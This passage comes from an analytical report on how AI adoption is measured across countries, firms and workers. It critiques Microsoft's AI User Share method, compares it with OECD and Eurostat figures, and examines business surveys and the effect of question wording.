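Open-weight models limit how far any country has to lag. A government can block a foreign website, and a company can refuse to serve a country, but neither can easily recall a file that people have already copied. The limit applies only to those with enough hardware to run the models. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs more than a terabyte of memory just to load.

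The largest gap may be between the best model available and the one people use. GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI's lighter model, scored 18 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, which puts Instant 13 to 16 months behind the frontier. That 18-point gap was bigger than the gap between the best American and Chinese models. In May 2026, someone in New York using Instant had a much weaker model than someone in Beijing using Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.

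### Where the concept helps and where it fails

The version lag is most useful for countries that build their own models or can't get foreign ones. For these countries, it gives a figure in months that one can compare over time, and even with the 11 to 14 years that a technology from 1983 took to arrive. It also distinguishes late access to good models from light use of them, which a count of users can't do.

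For countries with open access, the economists' definition has the same weakness as first use by anyone, because a single subscriber to the newest model makes the best version in use brand new. An average weighted by use would be better. If 90 percent of a country's use were on a model 13 months behind the frontier and 10 percent were on the frontier, the average lag would be 11.7 months. Calculating this for real countries would require figures on which versions people use, and Microsoft's user share doesn't separate users by version.

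The lag in AI's arrival, even if measured perfectly, would explain little of the difference in use between countries. In the Comin and Mestieri model, with the average value for technologies measured by output, a country that got a technology five months late would use about 14 percent less of it four years after its invention. In Microsoft's November 2025 figures, the gap is about sixfold, with 59.4 percent of working-age people using AI in the United Arab Emirates and less than 10 percent in some of the poorest countries.

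## The share of people who use AI

Microsoft's figures for the United Arab Emirates and the poorest countries come from its AI User Share, an estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use AI. Microsoft observes a sample of Windows computers and scales the result up to the whole country, using a method that Misra and colleagues describe in their technical paper. Web traffic and household surveys provide checks on the estimates, and both differ widely from them in some countries.

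### From Windows computers to a whole country

Windows computers send usage data, or telemetry, to Microsoft unless their owners opt out. Microsoft uses this data to work out what share of users visited any of 19 AI products, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and its own Copilot. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), the measure excludes AI features inside other software. It therefore misses anyone who uses AI only through an assistant in an office program.

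Microsoft includes only people with at least 90 minutes of activity in a month. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), this means all tracked activity, not just time spent on AI. The filter is meant to exclude people who rarely use their Windows computer, perhaps because they do most things on a phone. It also raises the measured share. Suppose 60 out of 100 Windows users pass the filter. If 24 of those 60 and 4 of the other 40 visit an AI site, the share is 40 percent with the filter and 28 percent without it.

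In parts of Europe, most users opt out of sending data, which leaves a small and possibly unusual sample. Microsoft therefore blends the figure for any country with a below-average opt-in rate with the world average:

adjusted share = r × raw share + (1 − r) × world average

Here r is the country's opt-in rate divided by the average opt-in rate. If the world average share is 15 percent, an invented country with a raw share of 40 percent and half the average opt-in rate would have an adjusted share of 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 15, or 27.5 percent. A country with a raw share of 5 percent and the same opt-in rate would go up to 10 percent. Blending moves unusually high and low shares toward the world average, and Microsoft's table of results doesn't list opt-in rates, so readers can't tell which countries' figures were affected.

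The next step is to allow for people without a computer. Microsoft divides the number of active Windows devices by Windows' market share to estimate the total number of PCs and tablets, then divides that by the working-age population. Because some people have several devices, the ratio can exceed one, so Microsoft rescales it:

device factor = 0.1 + 0.9 × (ratio − lowest ratio) / (90th-percentile ratio − lowest ratio)

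Suppose the lowest ratio of devices to people in any country is 0.05, and the 90th-percentile ratio, which nine-tenths of countries fall below, is 0.95. If the invented country has 0.60 devices per person, its device factor is 0.65. Multiplying 27.5 percent by 0.65 gives about 18 percent of working-age people using AI on a PC or tablet.

The device factor is a score relative to other countries, but Microsoft treats it as a share of people. A country at the 90th percentile gets a factor of 1, as though everyone there had a computer. The country with the fewest devices gets 0.1, which in this example is twice its actual ratio. A country's estimate can fall because computers have become more common elsewhere.

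Microsoft estimates AI use on phones by multiplying the desktop figure by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic. This assumes that AI use divides between phones and computers in the same way as other web use. If the invented country has equal mobile and desktop traffic, Microsoft would estimate that another 18 percent of people use AI on phones.

The total depends on how far the two groups overlap. If they are the same people, it is 18 percent, and if they are entirely separate, it is 36 percent. Microsoft assumes that using AI on one device is statistically independent of using it on the other, which gives 18 + 18 − 3.2, or about 33 percent. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the real overlap is probably larger, but expect a slight overestimate at most. If half the desktop AI users also used AI on their phones, however, the total would be 27 percent. Without blending, the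 invented country's total would have been 45 percent instead of 33.

Microsoft made individual estimates for only 111 of the 147 economies, those with enough data and at least 2 million people, and assigned the others a regional average. Nigeria, Niger, Ghana and Mali, for example, all have a share of 8.71 percent. Malawi has the same 8.91 percent as Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique, so its figure is not evidence for the suggestion in Microsoft's first diffusion report that Malawi's main language holds back AI use there. Burundi's regional average is 6.37 percent, which Misra and colleagues also express as a share of people with internet access. Because so few Burundians are online, this comes to 55 percent, higher than in Norway.

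Misra and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.83 between AI User Share and GDP per person. Richer countries probably do use AI more, but part of the correlation comes from how the share is calculated, because the device factor rises with the number of computers and richer countries have more of them.

The paper's argument that poor countries mainly lack access rather than demand has a related weakness. In the 15 economies with the lowest internet access (excluding those with regional averages), only 9 percent of working-age people used AI, compared with 17 percent across all 111. Among people with internet access, 23 percent used it in those 15 economies and 20 percent elsewhere. However, the minimum device factor of 0.1 raises the estimates for countries with few computers, and dividing by a small online population magnifies the effect. People who are online in a country where most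 aren't are also likely to be richer and better educated than the rest of the population.

### Growth from 2025 to mid-2026

Microsoft published half-yearly figures until it switched to quarterly ones in 2026. The first three rows below come from its first-quarter report. The last row comes from press accounts of the second-quarter report, which appeared on 21 September according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026).

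| Period | World, % | Global North, % | Global South, % | Gap, points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap between North and South has widened in every period. Microsoft wrote in its first-quarter report that use was growing more than twice as fast in the North, which is true in percentage points (2.8 against 1.3). Relative to where each started, use grew by 11 percent in the North and 9 percent in the South, and the ratio between them has hardly changed since early 2025. The gap in percentage points would also widen for a while if both regions were on the same S-shaped curve and the North were further along.

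If each figure is an average for its period, the share of people worldwide who use AI grew by about a third of a percentage point a month in both intervals. The first increase was 1.5 points and the second was 1.0, but the first runs from a half-year to a quarter, so the midpoints of its periods are four and a half months apart, compared with three months for the second.

Press accounts give different second-quarter figures for the United Arab Emirates, the leading country. البيان's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026) and RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026) report 73.3 percent, while IT之家 reports 70.1 percent. Microsoft's own report gives 70.1 percent for the first quarter, so IT之家 probably repeated the old figure and 73.3 is more likely to be right. IT之家 also says the world share grew by about 1 percent,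 when it grew by one percentage point, or nearly 6 percent.

Singapore came second at 64.3 percent, ahead of Ireland (49.9), France (49.6) and Norway (49.4). South Korea rose by 3.5 points to 40.6 percent, the largest gain in points according to RYT9, and has moved from 25th to 12th since the first half of 2025. The American share rose by 1.7 points, more than the average gain worldwide, but the country's rank did not change, and MediaPost described it as stalling in a headline.

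### Counting visitors to chatbots

*How people are using GenAI chatbots*, published in June 2026, presents a measure developed by the OECD that doesn't depend on Windows. It takes the analytics company Similarweb's estimates of how many different people visit the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites each month and divides them by each country's total population. In the countries of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments that works with the OECD, the average rose from about 18 percent in January 2025 to 28 percent in January 2026.

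Counting visitors instead of visits prevents a few heavy users from distorting the total in a small population. Misra and colleagues note that such distortion probably explains why a World Bank ranking by ChatGPT traffic per internet user put Brunei, Suriname and St. Kitts and Nevis at the top. The OECD's visitor figures rely on Similarweb, which extrapolates from a panel of users and is less reliable for small countries. They also exclude AI that people use through other software.

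The OECD's 28 percent is a share of the whole population, including children and pensioners, who use AI less, whereas Microsoft's 27.5 percent for the Global North in early 2026 is a share of working-age people. If 65 percent of the population and 90 percent of the visitors are of working age, the OECD's figure becomes about 39 percent of working-age people, more than 11 points above Microsoft's. The two figures cover different groups of countries, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

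The two measures disagree more about Singapore, where they differ on how fast AI use grew. The OECD measure rose from 36 to 63 percent during 2025, while Microsoft's rose from 58.6 percent in the first half of 2025 to 63.4 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The similar final figures are partly a coincidence, since 63 percent of all Singaporeans is more people than 63 percent of those of working age.

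A different denominator can't explain the different growth rates, because it changes the starting and ending figures by almost the same proportion. The different periods explain only some of the gap. If the OECD measure climbed steadily, it averaged about 42 percent over the first half of 2025, and a rise from 42 to 63 percent is still growth of 50 percent, compared with 8 percent in Microsoft's data.

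Japan and Türkiye follow the same pattern. Their rates more than doubled in 2025 by the OECD's measure, but Microsoft's figures rose by only 34 and 30 percent between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. One possible reason is that many of the new users are on phones. Microsoft assumes that AI use on phones moves in line with general web traffic, so it would largely miss a shift in AI use toward phones.

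### Asking people

Household surveys ask people directly. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, added a question on generative AI to its survey of people aged 16 to 74 in 2025, and found that 32.7 percent had used it in the previous three months. Among those aged 16 to 24, it was 63.8 percent. Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, cites these results and lists rates for 16 countries. Microsoft published its own estimates for at least ten of them for the first half of 2025:

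| Country | Eurostat, 2025, % | Microsoft, first half of 2025, % | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 44.1 | 17.7 | +26.4 |
| Austria | 39.4 | 29.1 | +10.3 |
| Portugal | 38.7 | 22.4 | +16.3 |
| Spain | 37.9 | 39.7 | −1.8 |
| Slovenia | 37.6 | 24.6 | +13.0 |
| Lithuania | 36.9 | 21.0 | +15.9 |
| Czechia | 35.4 | 26.0 | +9.4 |
| Hungary | 29.6 | 27.9 | +1.7 |
| Bulgaria | 22.5 | 25.4 | −2.9 |
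| Romania | 17.8 | 15.3 | +2.5 |

Eurostat's figures are about nine points higher than Microsoft's on average, and the two sources rank the countries very differently. The rank correlation between them is 0.13, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Leaving out Greece raises it to 0.40. Ten countries are too few to judge Microsoft's whole ranking, and the correlation would surely be higher in a group that included much poorer countries.

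The difference in age range makes the discrepancy harder to explain. Eurostat includes people aged 65 to 74, who use AI less, so its figures should be lower than Microsoft's. If this age group makes up a seventh of the people surveyed and 10 percent of them use AI, the Greek rate among younger people is about 50 percent, nearly three times Microsoft's figure.

Differences in definition explain more of the gap. Eurostat asks about generative AI tools in general, on any device, whereas Microsoft looks for particular products on Windows computers and estimates the rest. Survey respondents may also misremember, or count something that isn't generative AI. That could raise survey figures everywhere, but it doesn't easily explain why Eurostat's figure is 26 points above Microsoft's estimate for Greece and two points below it for Spain. Differences between countries in how people use computers and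 phones, which Microsoft captures only roughly, seem a more likely cause.

Türkiye appears in all three sources. Eurostat's survey found that 17.2 percent of people there used generative AI in 2025, but a single annual figure isn't enough to tell whether use doubled that year or grew by a third.

The survey is probably the better guide to the level of use, since it samples the whole population and doesn't rely on estimates of who owns a computer. But the question was new in 2025, people may understand it differently in different languages, and Eurostat's tables don't include standard errors. The survey also covers only Europe and a few neighbours, and is much slower than telemetry, with one round of results in a period when Microsoft published several.

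Other surveys can differ from both because they measure different things. Misra and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey from early 2024 in which 23 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT. That figure covers one product and includes anyone who had ever tried it, so it isn't comparable with Microsoft's 26.3 percent for the United States in the first half of 2025. Surveys of workers leave out students and pensioners.

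### Education and the use of AI

Surveys can also show who the users are, which Microsoft's published measure doesn't. In the EU in 2025, 49.0 percent of people with higher education used generative AI, compared with 25.7 percent of those with medium education and 22.3 percent of those with low education. New technologies usually spread first among the more educated, so Watanabe asked whether this gap is larger or smaller than the gap in internet use once was.

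Watanabe matched each country's rate of AI use in 2025 with the year when its internet use was closest to that level, allowing a difference of up to five percentage points. A comparison with today's internet use would be unfair because nearly everyone is now online. For Spain, where 37.9 percent used AI, the match was 2003, when 36.6 percent used the internet. That year, 71.2 percent of Spaniards with high education and 14.9 percent of those with low education used the internet, a gap of 56 points. In 2025, 50.6 percent and 20.2 percent of these groups used AI, a gap of 30 points.

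The gap was smaller for AI than for the internet in 15 of the 16 countries that Watanabe could match. The median gap was 28.6 points for AI and 56.4 for the internet. The ratio between the two groups was also smaller for AI in 13 countries, with a median of about 2.8 for AI and 3.9 for the internet.

The size of the reduction in the gap is uncertain. More Europeans have degrees now than in the early 2000s, so the same overall rate can result from different rates within each group. In two versions of the comparison that partly account for this, the gap shrank by only about 10 points (in eight countries) and 11 points (in seven), instead of 28. The result for ratios is also fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant after Watanabe dropped the five countries whose match was the first year of their internet data.

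Age also complicates the comparison, because Eurostat classifies people by the education they have completed. A 17-year-old still at school counts as having low education, and students are heavy users of AI. In Czechia, 47.2 percent of the low-education group used AI, compared with 35.4 percent of the whole population. But students were also early users of the internet, and when Watanabe compared only people aged 25 to 54, the percentage-point gap between education groups was still smaller for AI than for the internet in all 12 countries with suitable data.

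Most countries where the internet spread early, including Germany, France and Sweden, are not among the 16, because their internet data begin when use was already higher than AI use is now. The study therefore supports a fairly narrow finding, that in the parts of Europe that got online later, the gap in use between more and less educated people is smaller for AI than it once was for the internet. It doesn't show whether less educated users get as much out of AI as more educated users do, because the survey, like Microsoft's measure, counts occasional and heavy users alike.

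### What the rankings can bear

Microsoft doesn't give margins of error for its country figures, but comparing them with Eurostat's gives a rough substitute. After subtracting the average difference of nine points, the two sources still typically differ by about seven points on a country. In the first quarter of 2026, the 11 countries from Canada in 15th place to Italy in 25th were all within 7.1 points of each other, so their order could easily be wrong.

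Small changes in rank mean even less. Microsoft's first-quarter report highlights the rise of the United States from 24th to 21st, which put it only 0.1 to 0.3 points ahead of Denmark, Germany and Poland. *La France vient de progresser sur le classement mondial de l’IA* (Rakt, 2026) reports that France has climbed to fourth place, but it leads Norway by only 0.2 points.

Larger differences between countries are more credible. In Microsoft's figures, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore are more than 14 percentage points ahead of every other country, and the OECD also consistently ranks Singapore first among the countries it covers. The broad contrast between rich and poor countries would remain even if the estimates were off by seven points, although the figures for individual poor countries are often regional averages. Some errors may be far larger. Eurostat's figure of 44.1 percent for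 Greece would have placed it fourth in Microsoft's ranking for the first half of 2025, but Microsoft's own estimate placed it outside the top 30.

Changes over time within one country should be more reliable than comparisons between countries, because a constant error largely cancels out. South Korea's rise from 25.9 to 40.6 percent in about a year is too large to dismiss as noise, and both Microsoft and the OECD find rapid growth in Japan. The speed of growth is much less certain. Someone fitting a diffusion curve to Microsoft's data for Singapore would conclude that use is growing slowly and may be nearing its ceiling, while the OECD's data would lead them to conclude that it was still on the steep part of the curve in 2025.

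## The share of firms and workers that use AI, sector by sector

In late 2025, the main official survey of American businesses found that about 17 percent used AI, while a survey of American executives put the figure at 78 percent. The two surveys differ in who answers, what counts as use and whether large companies count for more than small ones. The same differences complicate comparisons between sectors or countries.

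### Three official surveys

The U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) covers about 1.2 million nonfarm employers, divided into six panels. The Bureau surveys one panel of 200,000 every two weeks, so each business is surveyed every 12 weeks. The survey asks whether the business used AI in any of its functions in the past two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8 percent of businesses used AI in the round ending on 3 May 2026. The rate was 39.7 percent in the information sector, 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, and about 14 percent in retail. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which republishes the Bureau's data, shows that by early October the rate had risen to 24.6 percent overall and was 27.6 percent in health care and social assistance.

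Eurostat's annual enterprise survey reached 157,000 firms in 2025. National statistical offices in 32 countries carry it out in the first quarter and exclude firms with fewer than ten employees. They ask the person responsible for IT, or the owner in a smaller firm, which of eight AI technologies the firm currently uses. These include speech recognition, text generation and machine learning for data analysis, and a firm that ticks any one of them counts as a user. In the EU, 20 percent of firms counted as users in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024 and 7.7 percent in 2021. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports shares from 42 percent in Denmark to 5.2 percent in Romania. Sectors differ even more than countries. In the 2024 round, about 49 percent of information and communication firms used AI, compared with about 6 percent of construction firms.

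Some of the rise in 2025 may have occurred because Eurostat added an eighth technology to its list that year, the generation of pictures, video and sound. It immediately became the second most common technology. A firm that used nothing else would have counted as a non-user in 2024.

Britain's Office for National Statistics asks about AI in its Management and Expectations Survey, which covers private firms with at least ten employees outside farming and finance. In the latest round, about 9 percent of firms reported using AI technologies, but that round took place in November and December 2023, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

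### What one change of wording did

Until October 2025, BTOS asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". The reported rate rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation. In November 2025, the Census Bureau changed the question to ask about use in "any of its business functions", and the rate jumped to 17.3 percent. The jump came from the new wording rather than a sudden rise in adoption. The Bureau says the old question concerned production rather than simple tasks such as drafting emails.

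Tasks outside production make up much of what businesses do with AI. In the EU, about 21 percent of the firms that use AI use it in production, compared with 35 percent that use it in marketing and sales, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026).

Listing examples of AI in the question also raises the reported rate. In a supplement to BTOS in the winter of 2023–24, the Census Bureau listed 18 kinds of AI, and 8.8 percent of businesses reported using at least one in production. At the time, 5 percent reported using AI in response to the standard question. But the supplement also asked about the past six months instead of the past two weeks, so the list accounts for only part of the difference.

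Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, estimated what share of American firms would have reported using AI in 2025 if asked a broad question. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose averages five times the share using it in production. Bick and colleagues applied this pattern to the American production rate of 7 percent in early 2025 and projected that 34 percent of American firms used AI for some purpose. The Census Bureau's new question found half that share. Applying the same method to the October 2025 production rate of 10 percent widens the gap, because the projection rises to 45.4 percent. Bick and colleagues suspect that a single general question still misses uses that firms would report if given a list.

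Another possibility is that Americans read the old question loosely. A consultant who drafts reports with a chatbot is arguably using AI to produce a service. A narrow reading of Eurostat's question is more likely, because it lists production as one of seven business functions and gives examples such as predictive maintenance and drones. The results for businesses with one to four employees, where the same person often handles both production and paperwork, fit this explanation. They reported above-average use under the old American question and below-average use under the new one. If the loose reading was common, the 34 percent figure is too high, and Bick and colleagues' comparison of production use in the United States (7 percent) and the EU (4 percent) exaggerates the American lead.

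### Counting firms and counting employees

Suppose an economy has nine firms with 10 employees each and one firm with 110, and that the large firm and one of the small ones use AI. The share of firms using AI is 2 out of 10, or 20 percent. If each firm is weighted by its number of employees, the share is 120 out of 200, or 60 percent.

The share of workers who use AI is a third figure. If 44 people at the large firm use it, along with 5 at the small firm that has adopted it and 11 at the other eight firms without their employers' knowledge, the share is 60 out of 200, or 30 percent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) finds evidence that in the United States some workers use AI at firms that have not adopted it, and some firms adopt it without their workers using it.

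Weighting matters a lot because firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of American firms but only 26.6 percent of employment, according to TechInformed, a trade publication. The table shows American rates from surveys taken within a few months of one another, including three compared in a Federal Reserve note (2026).

| What the rate counts | Date | Rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in production (Census Bureau) | September 2025 | 10 |
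| Firms using AI in any function (Census Bureau) | November 2025 | 17 |
| The same question, weighted by employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32 |
| Workers using generative AI | November 2025 | 41 |
| Firms using generative AI, executives' answers, weighted by employees | November 2025 | 54 |
| Firms using any AI, executives' answers, unweighted | Late 2025 | 69 |
| Firms using any AI, executives' answers, weighted by employees | November 2025 | 78 |

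TechInformed's article suggests that the size of large employers partly explains the gap between the Census Bureau's rate of AI use in any function, 18 percent in December 2025, and the executives' 78 percent. Weighting by employees leaves most of that gap unexplained, because it raises the Census Bureau's figure by about 14 points but also raises the executives' figure by 9.

### Why executives and consultancies report more

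*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The rate for Germany was 65 percent, compared with 26 percent in Eurostat's survey. The difference is largest for text generation, at 46 percent in the executive survey and 9 percent in Eurostat's.

In the American part of this survey, about 30 percent of firms have at least 100 employees, compared with roughly 2 percent of all American firms. Dropping the employee weights doesn't correct this overrepresentation, because the large firms are still in the sample. Even a perfect correction would leave a gap between the survey and the Census Bureau's figures, because the Bureau's rate of AI use was only 40.7 percent among firms with 250 or more employees in October 2026 (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census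 Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

The rest must come from the questions and who answers them. Yotzov and colleagues suggest that executives know more about AI use across the firm than whoever fills in the Census form. This explanation is less convincing for Germany, where Eurostat's questionnaire goes to the people in charge of IT. Bick and colleagues point out that the executive survey asks executives how often they personally use AI before it asks whether the firm does. An executive who has just reported using a chatbot for an hour a week may well count that as the firm's use.

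Consultancies' surveys of large companies produce higher figures for similar reasons. In McKinsey's 2025 survey on the state of AI, 88 percent of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function, and 38 percent worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. A company that big has many departments, and it counts as a user if any one of them uses AI. If each of 15 departments had an independent 10 percent chance of using AI, the company would have a 79 percent chance of counting as a user. People whose companies use AI are also probably more willing to answer a long questionnaire about it.

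The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payment records to report that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026, but the records come from customers of Ramp, a corporate-card company, who are not a random sample of American businesses.

### Workers in the United States and six European countries

Bick and colleagues avoided many of these problems by asking workers in seven countries the same questions at the same time. They surveyed people in the United States, Germany, Britain, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands. They collected about 5,000 responses per country in May and June 2025 and about 3,000 per country in January and February 2026. Respondents were aged 18 to 67 (18 to 63 in France) and had worked in the previous week. The questionnaire defined generative AI, gave examples such as ChatGPT, and asked, "Do you use Generative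 AI for your job?"

The respondents came from a commercial online panel. Bick and colleagues set quotas for age, sex, education, income and region, then weighted the answers to match official labour force data. They also corrected for the effect of question order. The 2025 questionnaire first asked whether people had heard of generative AI, and an experiment showed that asking this first lowers reported use, possibly because some people deny having heard of it to avoid further questions.

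In early 2026, 43 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with an average of 32 percent in six European countries. Britain had the highest European rate, at 36.3 percent, and Italy the lowest, at 25.6 percent. Americans spent 5.2 percent of all working hours using generative AI, roughly double the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy.

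The American rate had risen by 3.6 points since the first round, while the rates in Germany, France and Italy had risen by between 0.1 and 1.1 points. With random samples of this size, the American rise would be about three standard errors, and the other three would be indistinguishable from no change. Two rounds eight months apart are weak evidence of a trend, but in the firm data, too, the leading countries gained more points than the lagging ones. Among the countries in Eurostat's survey, the standard deviation of firms' AI use rose from 4.9 points in 2021 to 10 in 2025, but it fell relative to the EU average, from about 64 percent to 50. As with Microsoft's figures for the Global North and South, whether the gap is growing depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio.

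An online panel might attract people who are unusually comfortable with computers. Bick and colleagues used this kind of panel, and their rate of ChatGPT use in the United States is close to that from a survey that sampled home addresses at random. In Europe, their rates for workers differ from those in Eurostat's household survey by about three percentage points in France, Sweden and the Netherlands, but by 9.9 points in Germany and 12.5 in Italy. Bick and colleagues think Eurostat's Italian figure is too low, since another Italian survey had already found more use a year earlier.

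The pattern by sector is similar across the seven countries. In each, more than 48 percent of workers in information and communication used AI, compared with less than 33 percent in hotels and food services. In the United States, use also varied with workplace size, from 26 percent of workers in workplaces with fewer than ten employees to 53 percent in those with more than 250. In the smallest workplaces, Americans did not consistently use AI more than Europeans.

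### How much of the gap composition and management explain

If Americans more often work in software companies and large firms, the United States would have a higher rate even if similar workers behaved identically in every country. Bick and colleagues measured this with an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which splits a gap between two groups into two parts:

A_c − A_US = (X_c − X_US)β_US + X_c(β_c − β_US)

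Here A is the share of workers who use AI, X is the make-up of the workforce, and β is how strongly each characteristic goes with AI use. The subscript c stands for the European country. The first part is the effect of a different workforce, and the second is what remains. (The paper prints X_US in the last term, but then the two parts would not generally add up to the gap.)

For example, suppose half of American workers are graduates, and 55 percent of graduates and 30 percent of other workers use AI. The overall American rate is then 42.5 percent. Suppose also that in a European country 30 percent of workers are graduates, and 45 percent of graduates and 22 percent of other workers use AI, for an overall rate of 28.9 percent. The gap between the countries is 13.6 percentage points. The European country's smaller share of graduates accounts for 5 of those points (the 20-point difference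 in share multiplied by the 25-point difference in use between American graduates and other workers). The other 8.6 points arise because graduates and non-graduates both use AI less than their American counterparts.

Differences in workers' education, age, sex, occupation, industry and firm size explain 6.1 percentage points of the average gap of 10.9 with the United States, or about 55 percent. Occupation, industry and firm size account for two-thirds of the explained part, and demographics for the rest. These differences explain the whole gap for Sweden but none of it for Britain, which would have an even lower rate if its workforce had the same makeup as America's.

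Bick and colleagues also found that countries whose manufacturers score well in the World Management Survey, which interviews managers about their practices, tend to have more firms using AI. The correlation is 0.81, but across only eight countries. Data on individual firms and workers are more informative. In the British survey of 2023, 2 percent of firms in the bottom tenth for management used AI, compared with 20 percent in the top tenth. In their own survey, Bick and colleagues asked workers whether their employer rewards good performance, promotes on merit and deals with poor performance. AI use was 9.6 percentage points higher for each one-standard-deviation increase in an index of the answers.

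The index lost its predictive power once the analysis accounted for what employers did about AI specifically. Among workers whose employers gave them neither AI tools nor training, 47 percent used AI if the employer encouraged it and 10 percent if not. Among those given tools but no encouragement or training, 21 percent used it. Training made no difference after accounting for encouragement and tools. In the United States, 42 percent of employees got both encouragement and tools, compared with 17 percent in France and 16 percent in Italy.

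With encouragement included, the decomposition explains more than 95 percent of the gap with the United States in five of the six countries and 67 percent in Britain. Encouragement alone accounts for 80 percent of the average gap.

Bick and colleagues are clear that their evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that European employers could close the gap by encouraging AI use. The same person reports both the encouragement and the use, and someone who uses AI every day is more likely to have noticed that their manager approves. Managers may also start encouraging AI because their staff already use it. Sadun, in *Discussion of Mind the Gap*, adds that weak encouragement could be a sensible response to a country's labour laws and skills, or a failure of organisation, and that the two would call for different policies.

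*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) puts more weight on the workers. It uses face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, mostly from the first half of 2024, when 12 percent used generative AI for their jobs. National rates ranged from under 3 percent to about a quarter. Workers in occupations where AI could do more of the tasks were more likely to use it, especially if they had degrees, did more abstract work or had a say in decisions at their workplace. The results include no direct measure comparable to employer encouragement, so the two studies don't really contradict each other.

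### Large firms and their competitors

*Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, an OECD study of 15 countries, finds that larger firms use AI and other advanced technologies more, and that the mix of sectors doesn't explain the difference. The study uses microdata, the records of individual firms, which allow researchers to compare large and small firms in the same sector. A table of rates by size can't show whether large firms use AI more only because they are more common in the sectors where it is useful. Firms whose staff have more education and IT skills, and firms that had already invested in digital technology, also use these technologies more. Firms that use AI are more productive, but part of their advantage comes from those same skills and investments.

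Firms' plans to invest in AI also depend on what they think their competitors are doing. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, ran a field experiment on 3,300 firms in twelve EU countries. They asked each firm what share of similar firms had invested in AI in its own country and in Germany, France and Italy, then gave a random half of the firms the correct figures. Firms had substantially underestimated these shares both at home and abroad, and those given the correct figures planned to invest more themselves.

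When a firm expected the share of its domestic competitors that would invest to be one percentage point higher, its own expected investment rate rose by 0.57 points. A rise in the expected share of foreign competitors had no statistically significant effect. If every firm in a country reacted this way to every other firm's plans, an initial increase of one point would eventually grow to 1/(1 − 0.57), or about 2.3 points. This is at best an upper estimate, because firms can't see one another's plans and the experiment measured intentions, not spending. But the result suggests that publishing a national adoption rate can change the rate, and that borders affect the spread of AI even when the same products are sold on both sides.

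### Comparing one sector in two countries

A fair comparison of AI use by, say, Danish and American insurers would need surveys with the same definition of the sector, the same minimum firm size, and the same question about the same period. The surveys would also need similar respondents, the same unit of count (firms or employees), and enough insurers to keep the sampling error small.

Within Europe, Eurostat's survey comes fairly close to a like-for-like comparison between countries for most sectors. Construction firms in Denmark and Poland, for example, answered questions about the same list of technologies in the same quarter. The published tables don't allow a comparison of firms of the same size within a sector, which requires microdata like the OECD's. Eurostat's AI figures also leave out finance, including insurers.

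American and European surveys of firms aren't closely comparable. The Census Bureau includes firms of every size and asks one general question about AI use over two weeks, while Eurostat includes only firms with at least ten employees and asks about a list of AI technologies. The surveys also define sectors differently. Custom programming and IT consulting firms, which are some of the heaviest users of AI, count as professional services in the American classification but as information and communication in the European one. We therefore can't tell which side is ahead by comparing the American information sector's 39.7 percent with the roughly 49 percent measured two years earlier for its European counterpart.

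The worker surveys of Bick and colleagues solve the problem of wording, but their samples are small. The two rounds together have about 8,000 respondents per country. A sector with 4 percent of the workforce would have about 320 of them, which gives a margin of error of 5.5 points for a rate near 50 percent and nearly 8 points for the difference between two countries. That is precise enough to distinguish software from hotels in one country, but a margin of nearly 8 points is large compared with the average gap between American and European workers, which is 11 points.

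## How much AI is used, and for what

Counts of firms and workers miss growth in use among those who already use AI, and that growth has been large. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied organisations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the product's output rose sevenfold across all customers and nearly fourfold among those who were already customers at the start. For every unit of output in June 2025, six were added by March 2026, about three of them for existing customers, so a count of adopters would have missed about half the growth.

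### Hours, messages, tokens, money and tasks

AI use has no natural unit like the kilowatt-hour for electricity, and every candidate measure can rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with how much AI does for people.

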